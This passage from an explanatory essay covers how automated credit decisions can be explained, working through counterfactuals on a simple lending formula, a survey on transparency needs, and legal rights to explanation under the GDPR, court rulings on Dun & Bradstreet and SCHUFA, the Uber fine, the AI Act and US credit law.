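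The refused applicant wants to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her. She doesn't need a list of everything that went into her score of 0. She needs a difference between her record and a similar one that the lender would have approved. A counterfactual explanation states such a difference. To find one, software searches for the record x′ that is closest to her record x and still passes the threshold:

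minimise d(x, x′) subject to z(x′) ≥ 1

Here d is the distance between the two records. The applicant has one late payment, a five-year-old account and two enquiries, so any change that adds a full point is enough.

| Change | New score | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 1.0 − 0 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 1 | The payment becomes more than a year old, or she proves that it was never late |
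| No enquiries | 1.0 − 1.0 + 1.0 − 0 = 1 | The enquiries stop counting as recent, or she proves that they are not hers |
| A ten-year-old account | 1.0 − 1.0 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 1 | She waits five years |

Which of these is closest depends on how d is defined. Each changes one input, so they tie if d counts changed inputs. If d adds up the units, the late payment is closest at a distance of 1, compared with 2 for the enquiries and 5 for the account. Measuring account age in months would change that 5 to 60. Whoever defines d therefore influences which reason the applicant hears. Mixed changes also work, such as one enquiry fewer and an account two and a half years older.

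### Which reason to tell the applicant

If the lender can give only one reason, the late payment is probably the best choice. The applicant is likely to know whether she paid late, and she can dispute the entry if she didn't. If the entry is correct, it will stop counting within a year.

She also needs dates, which the counterfactual leaves out. Suppose the payment was late in early November 2025, and the two enquiries date from March 2026 and count for a year. By mid-November 2026 the late payment has dropped out and her account is five and a half years old, so her score is 1.0 + 1.1 − 1.0 = 1.1 and she gets the loan. But if she applies to another lender before then and this adds an enquiry, her score is only 0.6 and she is refused again. The most useful advice, provided the lender keeps the same formula, is to wait until mid-November and not apply for credit elsewhere in the meantime.

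An applicant can't make her accounts older, but knowing how the lender measured their age can give her the best argument for a review. The lender's code excluded the ten-year-old account she had recently closed. If the letter specifies that the lender looked at her "oldest open account", she can object that this ignores half of her credit history.

Software that suggests only changes people can make would hide reasons they cannot change. An applicant may be unable to act on "You would have been approved if you were a citizen", but needs to know it to challenge discrimination. The lender should therefore tell the applicant all three reasons, with the entry behind each and the date when it will change. If there were 30 inputs, the lender would have to select which to report and should say that other factors also counted.

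Participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* found counterfactuals harder to understand than a ranking of inputs by importance, and not detailed enough, although researchers often praise them as simple and brief. Freiesleben and colleagues also proved that a counterfactual can't show by itself that the refusal was a mistake.

### What a short explanation has to leave out

An applicant who is told "Without the late payment, you would have been approved" can't tell whether the lender uses the lending formula or refuses everyone with a late payment and approves everyone else, because the sentence is true in both cases. Someone with the same late payment and enquiries but a 12-year-old account would score 1.4 under the formula and get the loan, but would be refused under the stricter rule.

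Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, because different models can fit the same explanation. A general statement, such as "late payments lead to refusal", covers many cases but ignores the exceptions. A statement about one applicant can be exact, but it tells her little about how the model would treat other applicants or her own application next year. Only an explanation as detailed as the model avoids both losses, and giving one is practical for the scorecard but not for a language model.

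The loss matters most when people don't notice it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes how users draw unsupported conclusions about a model's general behavior from an explanation of one prediction. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) offers a possible remedy, which is to identify what an explanation leaves open and add a second one that covers part of it. For example, the lender could mention the late payment and add that a longer credit history can make up for it.

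### What different groups want to know

People may also want information that no explanation of a single output contains. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI systems or products, and 56 people who work on AI policy. They asked participants how important 13 kinds of information were and whether their own tools provided each kind.

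| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance, out of 100 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share who said it was available | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Said current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Knew of or had used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

All three groups most wanted accurate answers and protection of their personal data. But builders were more interested than users in how a system works, and users considered sources more important than the other two groups did. All three groups lacked information about how certain a system is, users most of all.

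The information people want also depends on the situation. Asked to pick the three most useful kinds of information, 12 percent of users chose a statement of what the system should not be used for when the question had little at stake, and 44 percent chose it when the question was about health. A developer that states these limits only in a system card will reach few of these people, because most users have never heard of system cards.

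The survey measured what people believed was available, so some of the gap may reflect information that exists but is hard to find. The researchers recruited most policymakers through personal contacts, and the users had chosen to use AI tools. On the health question, only 8 percent of users chose a way to seek a remedy, but someone refused a loan by a lender's model might well put that first.

### When an expert's check is more useful

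Independent audits were among the least popular choices. Only 4 percent of users picked them for the health question, and 121 of the 400 participants couldn't say whether audits were available for their tool. The participants were choosing information to help them judge a single answer, and an audit of the whole system helps little with that, so their choices don't show that audits are useless.

An explanation can help someone correct errors in the facts about herself, but an independent check is better for faults that show up only across many cases, like the service number indicator in the Dutch model. An independent check is also better when an organisation, such as a lender, has a reason to mislead, because each applicant sees only what the organisation chooses to show her.

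People who don't know enough to check an answer also need help from someone who does. The participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they read, but a chemist could have solved the chemistry problems independently. Someone who asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine is safer asking a pharmacist to confirm the answer than reading a longer explanation from the chatbot.

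Experts need access to the system or the facts, since even data scientists often don't know which explanation to trust. The public needs to know who paid for the audit, which version the experts examined and what they found. An audit also can't replace the explanation of an individual decision. If auditors find that 98 percent of the lender's decisions used correct inputs, the applicant still has to see the inputs used in her case to find out whether they were correct.

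## What explanations can people demand by law?

A loan applicant who wants to know what counted against her depends on the lender's goodwill unless the law gives her a right to find out. European law provides several overlapping rights, which differ in the decisions they cover and in who must give the explanation, while American law provides a single right that is older and simpler.

### The dispute over the GDPR

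Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation may make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects only if a contract with the person requires it, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly agreed. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about the decision's significance and expected consequences.

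Neither article uses the word "explanation". It appears in Recital 71, part of the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rights. In a 2017 article, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued that the GDPR contains no right to have an individual decision explained. On their reading, an organisation only has to describe in general terms how its system works. They took "envisaged consequences" to mean what the system will do, not what it has already done.

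Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed the same year. They argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it and helps her use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that anyone could neatly separate a general explanation from an individual one. The lending formula supports this doubt, because an applicant who knows the formula and her three inputs can work out why the lender refused her. A general description of a neural network that uses hundreds of inputs would not explain her result, so the dispute mattered most for the systems that people find hardest to understand.

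### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because her credit standing was too low. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had broken the GDPR because it had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment or properly justified why it couldn't.

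The court that had to enforce this decision asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what Dun & Bradstreet must hand over. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the ruling. An organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must also enable her to challenge the decision. This largely settles the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles.

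The Court held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A description of every step fails for the same reason, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an essay on the ruling and its critics. Many applicants couldn't use even the one-line lending formula, and they would learn even less from a full record of the lender's pipeline.

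An explanation that meets the standard could be short. The lender could write that it used three entries: a late payment in November 2025, two credit enquiries from March 2026, and her oldest open account, which dates from May 2021. It could add that the late payment hurt her application as much as five more years of credit history would have helped it, and that she would have got the loan if she had paid on time.

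The Court said that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the researchers who had denied that the right to an explanation existed, had promoted this kind of explanation with Chris Russell in a 2018 article.

The press release doesn't specify which change to mention, so the lender could truthfully name only the ten-year-old account and keep the applicant's attention away from a late payment she may be able to dispute.

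Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal its trade secrets, or other people's protected data, must also give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

This takes the decision away from the party with the strongest interest in secrecy. It also resembles the confidential inspection that would ease the conflict over training data disclosure laws. But it takes effort, because someone at the authority has to judge whether a weight of −0.5 on enquiries deserves protection, and few people will wait for the outcome when only a €10 phone contract is at stake.

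### When a credit score counts as a decision

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers automated decisions, and credit agencies used to argue that they made none. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which holds data on more than 68 million people, maintained that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. If this were correct, a refused applicant might get no explanation of the score from either. The bank may not know how the score was calculated, and the agency would not have to explain it because it made no decision.

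The Court of Justice closed most of this gap in December 2023. Mondaq's *Update Data Protection No. 161* explains that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if lenders give the score a determining role in granting credit. If a bank treats the score as a minor factor, the calculation falls outside this rule. The applicant's right therefore depends on how the bank used the score, which she usually can't observe.

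### Four customers against SCHUFA

Four people ran into this difficulty after they asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it had calculated their scores. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the letters they received. SCHUFA listed the data it held and the scores it had sent to companies in the previous twelve months. With each score, it gave the probability that the person would pay and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of the credit history.

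The claimants thought this was too little. In October 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden largely agreed and ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including how it weights the criteria. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set these orders aside and sent the cases back to Dresden.

The Dresden judges had not established whether any company had relied on the scores in a decision that seriously affected the claimants. Claimants must prove this themselves, but the Federal Court of Justice made it much easier. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), a claimant only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. Rijo reports that the federal judges named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of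 consumers.

Suppose the lender in the example had obtained a SCHUFA score on the morning of 14 May 2026. It refused the applicant the same day, so the presumption would help her, and SCHUFA would probably have to show that the lender had other reasons. If she had only looked up her score and found it low, she would have no claim under this ruling.

The judges mostly sided with the claimants on the weightings. Where a score was decisive, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed these ratings against each other. It can't refuse by citing business secrets in general terms. The letters from 2023 would not have been enough, as Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* also points out. However, the judges questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. They also found two of the claimants' requests too vague.

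Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) calls the result a partial success for SCHUFA, which seems about right. SCHUFA lost the argument about what it would have to explain, but the claimants still had no disclosure order about three years after their request.

Martin Baumann, a lawyer at the privacy organisation noyb, told the Berliner Morgenpost (*Schufa*) that the ruling gradually weakens the right, because people must first show that they suffered a serious disadvantage. Three weeks before the ruling, the legal scholar Ruth Janal had made a broader criticism in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (2026). She argued that, despite the rulings from Luxembourg, German civil courts had mostly carried on as before and found new arguments for their old position.

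Baumann's objection is strong in practice. A wrong entry does the least harm if the person finds it before she applies for a flat or a loan, but under this ruling she can demand an explanation only afterwards. The judges had some support in the text of the GDPR, which guarantees the information for automated decisions. But the guarantee applies "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a more generous reading.

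Reuters reports that an amendment to Germany's Federal Data Protection Act obliges SCHUFA, from 20 November 2026, to explain its calculations even if the person has suffered no disadvantage. When the judges ruled, it was not yet settled how the amendment would affect older scores and pending cases.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA had begun to replace the disputed scoring method before the ruling. On 17 March 2026, it introduced a score that uses 12 published criteria instead of about 250 data attributes. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* lists payment history, the number and age of credit accounts, credit enquiries, and the consumer's age among the criteria. Payment problems such as defaults and insolvency affect the score most. Each criterion earns points, so people can see how strongly it affects their score and recalculate the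 total without knowing statistics. They can look up their data and score in a free online account.

SCHUFA's new score works much like the scorecard version of the lending formula. The company, which scores most adults in Germany, has switched to a model that outsiders can follow, as Rudin recommends. It doesn't need LIME or SHAP to explain the score, because the table of points already shows how each entry counted. It would be useful to know whether the new model is less accurate, and by how much.

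People may still not learn why a bank refused them. They can see from the points how SCHUFA calculates the score, but not why it awards a certain number of points for an entry, and only the bank knows its own threshold. In a parliamentary paper published by the Bundestag (2026), the members who questioned the government wrote that the new model leaves consumers dependent on assessments that are hard to follow. This criticism is more convincing for the choices behind the calculation than for the calculation itself, which people can now repeat.

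The old score also remains in use, and SCHUFA plans to abolish it completely by the end of 2028. The two scales aren't comparable, so 98.5 percent under the old method doesn't convert to 985 points under the new one. Until the old score is abolished, a customer may understand every point of her new score and still be turned down because of the old one. Before she disputes a refusal, she should ask which score the bank received.

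### Uber and decisions without human review

Knowing the reason for a decision is of little use if nobody can reconsider it. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software decide whether drivers could work. The case began in France, where a human rights association complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

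The French authority, CNIL, cooperated in the case, and its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) sets out the grounds for the Dutch fine against Uber. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud and also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. The Dutch authority treated these decisions as automated because no human took part in them, and as serious because a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything. Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026) adds that Uber also failed to inform drivers about the automated decisions, and that the violations took place between 2018 and 2022.

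Uber disputes the decision and plans to appeal. It says it ended the policies in question years ago. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Uber also denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief.

The same report describes what could trigger a suspicion of fraud, such as a detour that the system classified as unnecessary. A driver who learns that a detour was the reason can reply that the police had closed the road. The software had no information about the closure, so the reply helps him only if it reaches a person who can restore his account. This is why the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention as well as to information.

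Under European regulators' guidance on automated decisions, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. The loan officer's confirmation of the refusal, half an hour after the model's result, would count as real human involvement only if she had looked at the case and could have approved the loan.

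### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act sets out what such a reviewer must be able to understand. For high-risk systems, it has separate rules for users and for affected people. These systems include credit scoring and software for selecting job applicants.

Article 13 requires the provider to design a system so that the organisations using it, which the Act calls deployers, can interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions that deployers can understand. These instructions cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where appropriate, they also cover its performance for particular groups of people. For the lending formula, good instructions would warn loan officers that the score already includes late payments and ignores closed accounts.

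Article 14 requires that the people who supervise the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Dutch benefits model, which gave officials a list of high-scoring families without showing why the scores were high, would hardly meet this standard. But Article 14 doesn't specify what kind of explanation supervisors need, and the experiments with apartment prices and mazes show that a badly chosen explanation can leave them no better at noticing mistakes.

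Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone who suffers serious adverse effects from a decision based on a high-risk AI system has the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

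A refused applicant might still get an incomplete explanation. A bank that bought her credit score could tell her that the score was the main element of the decision and that it fell below the threshold. This would describe the system's role correctly but not tell her why her score was low. She would then have to use her rights under the GDPR to get that explanation from the credit agency.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties generally apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly. A lender that keeps the same formula could therefore remain exempt for years.

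The starting date of Article 86 is harder to determine because the article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but refers to systems that the postponed chapter defines as high-risk. The cautious assumption is that applicants can't rely on it before December 2027.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies to lenders earlier, from 20 November 2026. If a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, a clear explanation, and a review of the decision. SmarterArticles points out, following the legal scholar Łukasz Górski, that automated processing only has to be "involved", whereas the GDPR requires a decision based solely on it. This may be the most useful of the European rights for refused borrowers, because they don't have to find out how much weight the bank gave to the score.

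### Specific reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders that refuse credit to either state their specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The rule applies whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision, so nobody has to argue about whether it was automated.

Under Regulation B, which implements the law, a lender can't simply tell the applicant that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. It has to name the principal reasons, such as late payments or the number of recent enquiries. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender must give the actual reasons even if the applicant won't see how they relate to her ability to repay.

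Under the commentary, a lender can choose the principal reasons in a scoring system by finding the inputs on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average of people who just passed or the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons. For example, all applicants might average half a late payment, a ten-year-old account and one enquiry, while those who just passed average 0.1 late payments, a six-year-old account and two enquiries.

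| Input | Points lost against all applicants | Points lost against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Account age | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Enquiries | 0.5 | 0 |

The first method in the table gives account age as the main reason, and the second gives the late payment. SHAP has the same weakness, since its results also depend on the comparison group. Here, though, the regulator has at least narrowed the choice to two sensible groups. The second is usually better for the applicant because it shows how she differs from people who got the loan.

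In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees the rule, stated in a circular that lenders can't use the complexity of their algorithms as an excuse for vague reasons. An agency can withdraw such guidance when its leadership changes, but lenders would still have to give specific reasons because the statute itself requires them.

The American right is also narrower than the European ones. The applicant learns the reasons but can't demand to know how the lender weighed them, and the Act gives her no right to have a human reconsider the case. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her see the credit report the lender used and dispute false entries in it.

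| | Decisions covered | Who has to answer | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated ones with serious effects | The organisation that decides, or the credit agency if its score is decisive | Which data counted, and how |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | The lender | An explanation, human intervention and a review |
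| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on listed high-risk systems | The organisation that uses the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit | The lender | The specific principal reasons |

### Can an explanation be lawful and useless?

Several researchers argued in 2026 that companies can meet these duties with technical explanations that don't help anyone. SmarterArticles brings together three of these arguments. Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed the literature that tries to connect the law with explanation methods and found that most of it fails. Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Freiesleben and colleagues proved that popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong.

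The Court of Justice requires an explanation that enables the person to understand and challenge the decision, so the criticism, taken literally, understates what the law demands. A lender that sends the applicant a chart of SHAP shares without naming the comparison group hasn't clearly met this requirement, and the chart is probably both useless and unlawful.

But someone has to enforce the requirement. The customer in the Austrian case had to go to court over a €10 contract, and the four SCHUFA claimants will start again in Dresden. Most people who receive an unhelpful letter will give up long before going to court. A company can therefore send such letters for years at little risk, despite what the Court has written about them.

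The proof by Freiesleben and colleagues applies to the counterfactuals that the Court suggested, even if they are true, clear and lawful. But the Court also requires an organisation to tell people which of their data it used, and a wrong entry is the kind of evidence that should overturn a refusal. This list of inputs is probably the most valuable thing the law gives a refused applicant, and the lender can produce it without an explanation method.

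These laws are hard to apply to large language models. A lender that used one to decide on loans would have to describe the principles "actually applied". It couldn't just pass on the model's own explanation, which may be as unreliable as Claude's account of adding by carrying the 1. The lender could find a sound counterfactual by running the application many times with and without the late payment. But it is doubtful that a court would accept this as a description of the principles, because it shows only that the late payment mattered, not how.

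These rights don't cover most of what chatbots do. The lender's chatbot wrongly told the customer that her late payment would count for six years, but it made no decision about her. She therefore can't use Article 15 to demand an explanation of the answer, even if she put off applying for a loan because she believed it.
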